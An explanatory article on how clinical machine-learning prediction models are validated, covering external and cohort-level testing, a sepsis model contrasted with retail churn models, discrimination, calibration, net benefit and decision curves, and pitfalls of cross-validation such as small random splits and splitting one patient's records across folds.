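# Validating clinical machine-learning models: external tests, patient cohorts and the limits of cross-validation

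## What clinical prediction models are and why they are tested more strictly than marketing models

A clinical prediction model is a rule or algorithm that uses a patient's data to estimate the risk of a present or future condition. Some models need only age, blood pressure and a few symptoms, while others use much of a patient's electronic hospital record. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) cites more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, more than 300 for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19. Clinicians routinely use very few of them, partly because developers often fail to test them fairly in the patients and settings they are meant for.

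One model that hospitals do use predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to severe infection in which organs start to fail. Early fluids and antibiotics are associated with lower mortality, so a few hours' notice is useful. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, offers the Epic Sepsis Model, which computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes and triggers an alert when the score passes the hospital's threshold. Wong, Currey and colleagues report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) that, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025.

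A diagnostic model estimates the chance that a patient has a condition now, and a prognostic model estimates the chance that the patient will develop it. Epic's model is prognostic because it is meant to warn before a patient meets the criteria for sepsis. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* presents a diagnostic model for family doctors judging whether a sick adult has sepsis. Testers can check a diagnosis fairly soon against a reference standard, but to check a prognosis they have to follow patients to see whether the predicted event happens. For PREDICT, a model of survival after early breast cancer, that takes five years, and the treatment patients get in the meantime affects the result.

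### Cohorts and kinds of validation

A cohort is a group of patients whom researchers select by place, period and entry criteria and whose outcomes they record. For example, Wong and colleagues studied a cohort of all adults with at least one sepsis score at the University of Michigan between November 2024 and March 2025. The development data are the patient records that the developers used to build the model.

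Validating a model means measuring how well it performs. Collins and colleagues warn against taking validation as a sign that a model is good, as people often do, because many models that have been through some form of validation still perform poorly.

Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same population used to build it. Developers may hold back a random part of the records for testing, or use cross-validation, in which they divide the records into five or ten parts, build the model on all but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms* (de Hond, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes internal validation as chiefly the developer's own check on the building process, necessary but not sufficient for safe use.

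External validation tests the unchanged model on new patients, who can differ from the old ones in three ways:

- Temporal validation uses patients from the same hospital at a later date. A hospital that wants to go on using its own model needs this.
- Geographic validation uses patients from another place. A hospital that wants to import a model needs this, and so does a company that wants to sell one widely.
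- Validation by type of setting, which de Hond and colleagues call domain validation, moves the model to a different clinical context, such as from hospital wards to nursing homes or from adults to children.

In one study, the team that built the family doctors' sepsis model tested it on patients from two Dutch hospitals, which changed both the place and the setting. The AUROC is the chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it. At a teaching hospital in the south, it was 0.80 for a simplified version of the model and 0.84 for the full one. At an academic centre in the north, it was 0.70. The two hospitals' data also used different definitions of sepsis, so the gap cannot be attributed to the patients alone.

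### Cohort-level validity

Cohort-level validity is a working phrase here, not a standard statistical term. It means acceptable performance in each cohort where the model will be used, and not only on average over shuffled records. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a sepsis model serves four large hospitals and a small one:

| Hospital | Patients with sepsis | Flagged in time | Share flagged |
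|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 164 | 82% |
| B | 200 | 158 | 79% |
| C | 200 | 162 | 81% |
| D | 200 | 156 | 78% |
| E | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 850 | 650 | 76% |

The model gave no warning for four in five sepsis patients at Hospital E, yet its overall figure of 76% looks respectable. Had it flagged 80% of the sepsis patients there, the overall figure would have risen only to 80%. If the developers shuffle all the records and cross-validate, each test part will contain roughly the same mixture of the five hospitals and will also come out near 76%.

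Real hospitals differ less starkly than that, but a model's performance still varies between them. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems and found that a sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. To flag 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have flagged fewer than 60%. These differences remained even though all four systems had first tuned the model to their own past patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a wider AUROC range for the model's first version, from 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

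Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) conclude in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that nobody can declare a model permanently valid, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. They think even good results from tens of locations leave some doubt about the next one. A claim that a model is valid for a cohort therefore always applies to named places and periods.

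### A sepsis model beside a churn model

Retailers also predict what individual people will do, but they use their models on much weaker evidence. They often predict churn, which is when a customer stops buying. *Customer Lifetime Value Prediction Using Embeddings* (Chamberlain, Cardoso and colleagues, 2017) describes the system at ASOS, an online fashion retailer that then had 12.5 million active customers and counted a customer as lost after a year without an order. ASOS tested its model by forecasting from past dates for which it already knew the outcomes, and had no need to test it at another retailer. The AUROC for churn was 0.798, lower than the sepsis model's at any of the four health systems.

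This is good enough for ASOS partly because mistakes in marketing do less harm than mistakes in medicine. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments at *The Boston Globe*, which tried to keep subscribers by cutting the price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. A discount given to a reader who would have stayed anyway costs the newspaper $15.52. If the newspaper overlooks a reader who is about to leave, it loses a subscription, which a later offer may win back. In the sepsis study, about one in ten patients with sepsis died in hospital, and a delay in treating them cannot be undone. False alarms also burden staff, who would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

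It also matters who bears the losses from a model's errors. The newspaper bears its own, and a gain on one reader makes up for a loss on another, so it is right to care about the average. Good results at Hospital A do not make up for a wrong prediction about a patient at Hospital E.

A retailer predicting churn learns of its mistakes later than a hospital predicting sepsis. ASOS had to wait a year to find out how accurate its live predictions were, whereas patients with sepsis typically met the criteria within hours of arriving. But the retailer has a complete record of its customers' orders, while a hospital has to infer sepsis from the patient's record. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so an untreated patient could never count as a case. Automated criteria like these also agree only imperfectly with physicians'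 manual chart reviews.

The largest difference is probably that marketing models are easier to test by experiment. In an A/B test, a company shows a new version of its product to a random set of users, keeps the old version for the rest and compares the two. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020) report in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft run over 20,000 such experiments a year. A test starts on a small percentage of users. The first results arrive within minutes, the software automatically stops the test if an important measure falls too far, and the final result is usually based on one to two weeks of data. About two-thirds of the ideas that had looked promising failed to bring the intended improvement.

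With such a system, a retailer can accept a weak test on past data because it can immediately run a strong test on the live customers for whom the model will be used. That test also measures what the company wants to know. *Segment Discovery* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which an e-commerce company sent messages to customers to keep them from leaving. Messaging the 6.5% of customers whose behaviour the message was most likely to change worked better than choosing recipients by their retention score, and it raised retention by a relative 2.35% over the old policy. The company could not have learned this by measuring how accurately the score predicted churn.

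Hospitals can run randomised trials, but many medical outcomes need longer follow-up than marketing outcomes, and the trials raise different ethical questions. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of the sepsis model without alerting staff, but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. When live experiments are hard to run, validation has to rely more on tests using existing patient records.

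Those tests also have to cover more varied settings. ASOS sold through eight national websites, but it held all the data itself and used its model on the same customers whose data had trained it. The second sepsis model went to 95 organisations, each with its own patients, laboratories and habits of ordering tests. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, says a model with purely biological inputs and outputs should work everywhere. But he thinks a model that depends on how a hospital runs, such as a sepsis model, doesn't need to work at other hospitals. Hospitals could share the method for building the model and each train their own. This would remove much of the need for geographic validation, though Shah still wants every hospital to test whatever it builds or buys.

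Retailers can replace a model almost whenever they want. ASOS retrained its model every day, and *When to Retrain* (2026) lists nightly retraining as common practice among teams that run such systems. If the new version does worse, the team goes back to the old one. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) treats going back as routine and proposes that every retrained model pass a limited trial before full release. A new version of a clinical model needs new evidence, and hospitals are slow to switch. Epic released its second sepsis model in 2022, and three years later more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

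Both kinds of model affect the outcomes they predict. A discount can make a prediction look wrong by keeping a customer who would have left. Van Calster and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where effective treatment of high-risk patients prevents the events that the model predicted. Sepsis alerts can also make predictions look right. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, the alert can contribute to the patient being counted as a sepsis case. Sepsis rates at the four health systems stayed close to their historical level after the new model was introduced, which makes a large distortion less likely. A retailer can measure the effect of its offers by withholding them from a random group of customers, but a hospital cannot leave a random group of septic patients untreated. It could withhold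 the alerts from some wards only with the safeguards of a trial.

Finally, a clinician may have to defend a decision about one person, whereas a shop seldom has to explain why it gave one customer a discount and not another. At the threshold that flagged 60% of sepsis cases, between 74 and 87 of every 100 flagged patients did not have sepsis, so the score alone is a poor reason to treat anybody. Liu, Estiri and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Model Development and Validation*, note that clinical users may want to understand a model well enough to trust it, or to get liability insurance for acting on it.

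### Where the contrast weakens

Marketing models are not necessarily stable or well tested. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a web shop whose young customers start to behave differently. The shop's churn model still holds if its own advertising has drawn in more young people, but not if a rival's campaign is luring them away. Automatic monitoring of the input data cannot distinguish these two cases before the churn figures arrive, a month or a year later.

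A worse case comes from a marketplace for business services. *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) examines why the marketplace's warning system flagged a customer as shrinking when that customer's spending was at a record high. The system had learned from a label that compared six months of spending with the six months before, so any customer entering a quiet season counted as in decline. Comparing each period with the same months a year earlier removed about one warning in three. The old model's AUROC of 0.767 on held-out data did not reveal the fault, because the held-out records carried the same faulty label. Hospitals that infer sepsis from antibiotic orders run a similar risk. The marketplace could tolerate the fault for a while because it only led account managers to make some unnecessary calls.

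Some commercial decisions are also subject to strict rules. A US lender that refuses an application for credit must give the applicant the specific reasons or explain how to ask for them. As in medicine, the decision is about one person, who bears the consequences.

Retail testing methods work in some areas of medicine. Kohavi and colleagues describe how NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, completed ten randomised A/B tests within a year, on several hundred to several thousand patients, at an annual cost of $350,000. Rewording a prompt to doctors increased prescriptions of medication to stop smoking, but telephone calls after discharge made no difference to readmissions. DataTalks.Club's *Healthcare ML Validation*, a weaker source because it consists of notes from podcast interviews, states that health-app teams can A/B test low-risk changes but need stronger safeguards for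 changes that carry medical risk.

How strictly a model should be tested therefore depends on the features of the decision it supports, and whether it is used in health care is only a rough guide to those features. Liu and colleagues similarly write that the need for external validity depends on the model's purpose, how much it decides by itself and the action it triggers. One of their examples of a medical use is a model that estimates who will miss an appointment for a scan. A hospital that builds such a model from its own records and uses it only to send reminders can reasonably test it much as ASOS tested its churn model.

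## How a model's performance is measured

Most clinical prediction models estimate each patient's risk of an outcome, and testers compare those risks with what happened to the patients. They check discrimination, meaning whether patients who had the outcome were given higher risks than patients who didn't, and calibration, meaning whether the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurred. They should also check whether doctors who act on the risks would do more good than harm. A model can pass any of these checks and fail another.

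### Why the same model gives more false alarms at one hospital

Take an invented model that predicts which patients will get a serious infection after surgery. Doctors give preventive treatment to everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%. This cut-off is the risk threshold, and the model flags everyone at or above it. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it leaves unflagged, here 85%. At Hospital A the incidence, the share of patients who get the infection, is 10%. At Hospital B it is 4%. For 1,000 patients at each hospital, the results are:

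| | Formula | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected and flagged (true positives) | TP | 80 | 32 |
| Infected, not flagged (false negatives) | FN | 20 | 8 |
| Not infected but flagged (false positives) | FP | 135 | 144 |
| Not infected, not flagged (true negatives) | TN | 765 | 816 |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 85% | 85% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 37% | 18% |
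| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 97% | 99% |

The PPV halves although the model is the same, because Hospital B has fewer infected patients to find and slightly more uninfected ones to flag by mistake. In terms of incidence:

PPV = sensitivity × incidence / [sensitivity × incidence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − incidence)]

A doctor deciding about a flagged patient needs the PPV. Sensitivity and specificity start from the outcome, which the doctor doesn't know yet.

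The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals to isolate the effect of incidence. In practice they may well differ. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* that such measures can change dramatically with case mix and workflow. If infections at Hospital B are milder and harder to predict, the model will catch fewer than 80% of them.

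### Discrimination

Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity for every possible threshold, and the AUROC is the area under it. Testers can also calculate it by pairing every patient who had the outcome with every patient who didn't:

AUROC = (pairs in which the patient with the outcome has the higher risk + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

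Hospital A has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If the infection model has an AUROC of 0.90, it ranks about 81,000 of them correctly. A perfect model would rank all of them correctly and have an AUROC of 1.

The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing all of a prostate cancer model's predicted risks by ten. The AUROC would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it is 4% and would turn down a biopsy he needs. The AUROC also doesn't depend directly on incidence, though it changes with case mix.

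### Calibration

The simplest check of calibration is the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio:

O:E = number of patients who had the outcome / sum of all predicted risks

Suppose the infection model's predicted risks are accurate at Hospital A. They add up to 100 expected infections, and 100 patients get one, so the ratio of observed to expected infections is 1. At Hospital B the risks add up to about 80, but only 40 patients get an infection, so the ratio is about 0.5. On average, the predicted risks there are about double the actual risks. If sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals at every threshold, infected patients have the same distribution of scores at both, and so do uninfected patients. But because infection is less common at Hospital B, a patient with any given score is less likely to be infected there. The overall odds of infection are 1:9 at Hospital A and 1:24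 at Hospital B, and the odds at every score fall in the same proportion. A patient at Hospital B with a predicted risk of 10% therefore has an actual risk of 4%.

The calibration intercept and slope come from regressions on the log-odds scale, where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]:

- Intercept: logit(actual risk) = a + logit(predicted risk). The ideal value of a is 0, and a negative value means that the risks are too high overall. At Hospital B it is ln(9/24), or about −0.98.
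- Slope: logit(actual risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk). The ideal value of b is 1. Below 1, the predictions are too extreme: too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Above 1, they are too close to the average. At Hospital B the slope is still 1, because all the log-odds are off by the same amount.

A model can do well on any one of these measures and still be wrong. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) used data from 38,642 patients to test a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. Its O:E ratio was 1.01, close to ideal, but its slope was 0.72 because it overestimated risks above about 20%. They also tested a model that predicts breast cancer recurrence. Its slope was an acceptable 1.10, but its O:E ratio was 1.27, which means recurrences were 27% more common than predicted.

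A calibration curve shows where such errors lie by plotting the observed share of patients with the outcome against the predicted risk. A perfect model follows the diagonal. Many researchers instead sort patients into ten equal groups and plot ten points. In the heart attack data, nine of the ten groups had predicted risks below 20%, so the points hid most of the error, which a smoothed curve through all the patients revealed. The error may not matter much, since the predictions were accurate between 5% and 10%, where Riley and colleagues expect doctors' decisions to change. Even a perfect curve can hide errors that cancel out, for example between older and younger patients with the same predicted risk.

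The Brier score combines discrimination and calibration. It is the average of (predicted risk − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0, and a lower score is better. Brier scores are hard to compare between hospitals because a useless model that gives everyone the hospital's average risk would score 0.09 at Hospital A and 0.04 at Hospital B. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by dividing the model's score by the useless model's score and subtracting the result from 1.

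### Good ranking with the wrong risks

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients by risk almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. Someone choosing by AUROC would have picked NICE Framingham, which would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment at a 20% risk threshold, against 110 for QRISK2.

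Calibration can also worsen while the AUROC stays stable. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on why no model is permanently valid, cite a study that tested it on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. By the end, the model's average predicted risk was 7.6%, while 2.8% of patients died. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that calibration usually suffers more than discrimination when a model moves to a new place or period. Cabitza and colleagues call calibration the more transportable property, but discrimination held up better in the EuroSCORE study.

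### Net benefit and decision curves

To judge whether miscalibration matters, or whether an AUROC of 0.90 is enough, testers need to know what doctors will do with the prediction. The risk threshold contains that information. Doctors who treat at 10% accept up to nine unnecessary treatments for each patient who needed one, so they regard a missed infection as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Net benefit uses this exchange rate, with N patients and threshold t:

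Net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t)

At a 10% threshold, t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so the infection model's net benefit at Hospital A is 0.080 − 0.135/9 = 0.065. This is equivalent to correctly treating 65 patients in every 1,000 and treating nobody unnecessarily. At Hospital B, the net benefit is 0.032 − 0.144/9 = 0.016.

A model should have a higher net benefit than treating no one or treating everyone, since neither policy needs a model. Treating no one always has a net benefit of 0. Treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.10 − 0.90/9 = 0 at Hospital A and 0.04 − 0.96/9 = −0.067 at Hospital B. The model is better than both policies at each hospital because its net benefit is above 0. Its lower net benefit at Hospital B is partly unavoidable, because net benefit can never exceed the incidence. The model achieves 65% of that maximum at Hospital A and 40% at Hospital B.

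Suppose the supplier releases a version that ranks patients in the same order but inflates their risks, so that someone at 3% in the old version gets 10%. The AUROC is still 0.90. More patients pass the threshold, which raises sensitivity to 95% and lowers specificity to 60%. At Hospital A, the net benefit falls to 0.055, which is still better than having no model. At Hospital B, it is 0.038 − 0.384/9 = −0.005, so treating no one would be better than following the model, even though it ranks patients very well. Net benefit is positive only when the PPV is above the threshold, and the PPV at Hospital B is 9%, below the threshold of 10%.

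Doctors and patients don't all choose the same threshold. Vickers and Elkin introduced a method for this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, for the model and for the two simple policies. For the original infection model, with invented figures for two more thresholds, some points on the curve would be:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | A: model | A: treat everyone | B: model | B: treat everyone |
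|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 74% | 0.078 | 0.053 | 0.023 | −0.011 |
| 10% | 80% | 85% | 0.065 | 0 | 0.016 | −0.067 |
| 20% | 66% | 93% | 0.050 | −0.125 | 0.010 | −0.200 |

The model outperforms the alternatives in every row, so it looks useful to anyone who uses one of these thresholds. Vickers and colleagues warn against using the curve to pick the threshold where the model does best and then telling doctors to use it. Clinicians should first agree on a reasonable range of thresholds, based on the harms of treating and of not treating. If the model outperforms the alternatives in only part of that range, its benefit is unproven.

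Even a good model can be only modestly better than a simple policy such as treating everyone. ADNEX estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) analysed its results for 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. The AUROC was 0.91. At a 10% threshold the model flagged 578 women, 414 of them correctly, for a net benefit of 0.443. Advanced surgery for everyone would have had a net benefit of 0.428. The difference is equivalent to sparing about 13 women in every 100 an unnecessary advanced operation without missing any more cancers. That gain is probably worth having, but its size can't be worked out from the AUROC.

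Net benefit leaves out the cost and trouble of running the model unless the analyst subtracts them. It is also calculated from records, using an agreed exchange rate between true and false positives, so it does not show that patients fared better.

### Why no AUROC is high enough

Researchers sometimes declare a model validated because its AUROC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8. Van Calster and colleagues wrote in 2023 that such criteria "lack scientific underpinning". The AUROC does not account for the harm of each kind of error, so no cutoff can separate useful models from useless ones. What counts as high also depends on the condition. Riley and colleagues note that 0.8 might be high where strong predictors exist, and that 0.6 might be high where prediction is difficult. The sepsis model's AUROC was above 0.8 at all four health systems, yet most of its alerts were false.

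When two models are both well calibrated, the one with the higher AUROC isn't always better. Van Calster (2020) gives an example in which the model with the lower AUROC had the higher net benefit at a 20% threshold. At that threshold, its specificity was 26.4%, compared with 19.1% for the other model, and their sensitivities were almost the same.

### Which measures to report

The 2024 overview that analysed ADNEX compares 32 performance measures. Its final version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025. The overview lists four items as essential: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. Researchers may also report sensitivity with specificity, or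 PPV with negative predictive value, as descriptive measures.

The overview asks whether each measure is proper, meaning that wrong risks cannot beat the true ones on average, and whether it either leaves the costs of errors out or weighs them correctly. Seventeen measures passed both tests. The only one to fail both was the F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

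F1 became popular because plain accuracy, (TP + TN)/N, is misleading for rare conditions. At Hospital B, the infection model is 85% accurate, while a model that never flags anyone is 96% accurate. But F1 can favor worse risk estimates. In a simulation with known true risks and a 10% threshold, Van Calster and colleagues found that F1 was higher for a deliberately distorted version of the risks (0.56) than for the true risks (0.50). Net benefit was correctly higher for the true risks (0.23) than for the distorted ones (0.18). Correcting ADNEX's risks, which were too low, also reduced its F1 from 0.82 to 0.76, while its net benefit hardly changed.

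Researchers disagree more about the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots PPV ("precision") against sensitivity ("recall") at every threshold. Researchers often approximate the area by average precision, the sum of (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ, where Pₖ and Rₖ are the precision and recall at the k-th threshold, ordered from highest risk to lowest. Supporters of the AUPRC point out that it penalises false positives among the highest-scoring patients, which matters when a condition is rare. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) makes this argument, and *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports average precision alongside the AUROC for a similar reason.

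Van Calster and colleagues advise against the AUPRC for models that support medical decisions because it leaves out true negatives, the patients whom the model correctly spares treatment, and because it changes with incidence. A model no better than chance would have an AUPRC of about 0.10 at Hospital A and 0.04 at Hospital B. McDermott, Hansen and colleagues (2024) also object on grounds of fairness. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, they prove that when incidence differs enough between groups of patients, choosing models by AUPRC favours improvements in the group with the higher incidence.

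Cabitza and colleagues criticise the AUROC because it includes thresholds no doctor would use. They would restrict it to the clinically relevant thresholds or average the net benefit over them. Van Calster and colleagues reject the restricted AUROC because a fixed minimum sensitivity can imply very different risk thresholds, depending on incidence and specificity. Both groups recommend net benefit at clinically relevant thresholds.

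Supporters of the AUPRC are right that the AUROC does not show false alarms, but the AUPRC is a poor remedy. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software for spotting early cancer in the oesophagus, notes that neither measure shows the burden of false positives in practice. A hospital can read that burden directly from the PPV and the number of patients flagged at its own threshold. At Hospital B, staff would treat 176 of every 1,000 patients, 144 of them unnecessarily.

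## What cross-validation measures and what it misses

A model usually performs better on the patients used to build it than on new ones. With enough predictors, it can fit chance patterns in the development data as well as real ones, which is called overfitting. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with data on 20,207 injured patients from the CRASH-2 trial. They built models of death within 28 days from four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten unrelated to the outcome. A model built on all the data had an AUROC of 0.815. When they built models on small samples and tested them on the same patients, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to almost 1 and was much too high on average. Performance measured this way is called apparent performance. Cross-validation and bootstrapping both give more realistic estimates.

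### Cross-validation and bootstrapping step by step

In k-fold cross-validation, k is the number of parts. With 1,000 patients and k = 10, the steps are:

1. Divide the patients at random into ten groups of 100, called folds.
2. Set the first fold aside and build a temporary model on the other 900 patients. Repeat every step that goes into the real model, including the choice of predictors.
3. Test the temporary model on the 100 patients set aside.
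4. Do the same for the other nine folds, so that every patient gets a prediction from a model built without them.
5. Average the ten results.
6. Build the final model on all 1,000 patients.

The developers discard the ten temporary models and report their average score as the expected performance of the final model. This score depends partly on how the patients were randomly divided into folds, so it helps to repeat the procedure with new random divisions and average the results.

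Bootstrapping estimates how far the apparent performance is too high, and subtracts that amount:

1. Build the model on all 1,000 patients and measure its apparent performance.
2. Draw 1,000 patients at random from the same data, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some patients will appear several times and about 37% not at all.
3. Build a new model on this bootstrap sample, again repeating every step.
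4. Measure the new model's performance on the bootstrap sample and on the original 1,000 patients. The first figure minus the second is the optimism.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 500 times and average the optimism.
6. Subtract the average optimism from the apparent performance.

Suppose the apparent AUROC is 0.85, and the bootstrap models average 0.87 on their own samples and 0.81 on the original patients. The optimism is the difference between those averages, 0.06, so the corrected AUROC is 0.85 − 0.06 = 0.79. Collins and colleagues note that cross-validation often performs about as well as bootstrapping.

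### What the result refers to

Cross-validation never tests the final model. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish two quantities that it might be estimating:

- Err_XY is the error of the model fitted to the actual development data (X, Y), on an endless supply of new patients from the same population.
- Err is the average of Err_XY over all the development datasets of that size that the developers might have drawn from the population.

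A hospital about to use a model wants to know Err_XY, the error of that particular model. Bates and colleagues prove that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation is better seen as an estimate of Err, the average error of models that the same procedure would produce from different training samples. The cross-validation result depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the patients' outcomes and the fitted values, while the model's true error depends only on its coefficients. If the noise is normally distributed, the residuals and coefficients are statistically independent for any given set of predictor values. A low cross-validated error therefore doesn't indicate that this model is better than those the procedure usually produces. The same result holds for bootstrapping. The proof is limited to linear regression, but researchers had already noticed that cross-validation tracks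 the error of the model in hand only weakly.

The usual confidence intervals are also too narrow. Analysts typically divide the standard deviation of the n individual prediction errors by √n, which assumes that the errors are independent. But the errors are correlated, because each patient is used to test one temporary model and to train the others. Bates and colleagues simulated datasets of 90 patients with 1,000 predictors, of which only four mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10%. This ratio of predictors to patients is extreme, but not unusual in studies of medical images or genes.

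### Random splits and small samples

Many developers use neither method and instead split their data once at random, often building the model on 70% of the patients and testing it on the other 30%. Collins and colleagues tried this on the CRASH-2 data too. A sample of 200 patients leaves 140 for building the model and 60 for testing it, and at the trial's death rate only about nine of those 60 would have died. In small samples like this, the models were worse because they were built on less data, and the test results varied widely. Bootstrapping on the full sample came closer to the AUROC of 0.815. In very large samples the split did no harm but was unnecessary, because even the apparent performance was accurate. Researchers who get a poor result from a random split may also be tempted to split again until they get a good one.

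In *Validation in prediction research*, Steyerberg wants to abolish random splits. One example is a leukaemia study that held back ten of its 54 patients for testing. Three of the ten relapsed, and the model had put exactly those three in its high-risk group. Steyerberg simulated 100,000 tests of this size for a model with a true AUROC of 0.80. The model separated the patients perfectly in 15% of the tests and did worse than chance in 5%. The middle 95% of AUROCs ran from 0.43 to 1.00. With 100 relapses in the test set, the range narrowed to 0.75 to 0.85, and with 500 it narrowed to 0.78 to 0.82.

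A small test set can make a modest model look excellent. MammaPrint, a 70-gene test for breast cancer, was built on data from 78 patients and validated on 19, with a relative risk of 18 in its first publication. The relative risk was 5.1 in a later study of 295 women and 2.4 in a trial of 6,693.

Steyerberg recommends at least 100 patients with the outcome for a separate validation study, and preferably more. Developers with fewer should use all their patients in cross-validation or bootstrapping, and treat the result as exploratory. Both methods still give imprecise estimates when the sample is small, so developers should also report how much the estimate varies. For databases with hundreds of thousands of patients, Steyerberg advises examining how performance differs between hospitals or practices instead of checking the average.

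Collins and colleagues accept that a single split may be the only option when a large neural network takes too long to build ten or 500 times, or when datasets cannot legally be combined. Both parts of the split still have to be very large.

### Records of one patient in several folds

Cross-validation works only if the test patients are as new to the model as future patients will be. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, show how easily this goes wrong when each patient has many records. They imagine two healthy people who walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second and two people with Parkinson's disease who walk at 0.6 and 0.2, with ten recordings of each person. Speed is a poor guide to the disease in this group, and a model would be right about half the time on a person missing from its training data. But if the developers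 shuffle all 40 recordings into folds, the training data will include other recordings of the person being tested. The model can then match each speed to a person whose diagnosis it has already seen, such as 0.4 metres per second to one of the healthy people, and its accuracy is 100%.

Saeb and colleagues measured the effect on smartphone sensor data from 30 people doing six activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs. When they split by record, the model misclassified about 2% of the records, however many people they included. When they split by person, the error was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with all 30. Illness would be even easier than activity to confuse with identity, because a patient's diagnosis is the same in every record. Among 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, 28 split by record. Their median error was 5.6%, compared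 with 13.0% for the papers that split by person.

All of a patient's records should go in the same fold. This includes hospital data, where one patient may have several admissions and hundreds of sepsis scores. *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation*, a tutorial on health care data, warns against dividing a patient's records between folds. The exception is a model meant to predict what will happen to patients whose earlier records were used to build it. Developers should then split each patient's records by time, using the earlier ones for building and the later ones for testing.

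Splitting the data by patient makes the test fairer but doesn't fix the model. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (2017), Little describes the underlying problem as confounding between identity and diagnosis. If the development data contain only a few people, a complex model can still learn to identify those people instead of the signs of their illness.

### Preparing the data before splitting

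Radiomics means computing hundreds or thousands of measurements from a medical scan and using them to predict, for example, whether a tumour is aggressive. Developers usually keep only the measurements most closely related to the outcome. If they choose them using all the patients and cross-validate afterwards, the test patients have already influenced the model. Among thousands of measurements, some will match the outcome by chance in this group of patients. The developers pick those, which then also appear predictive in the test folds because the same patients were used to choose them.

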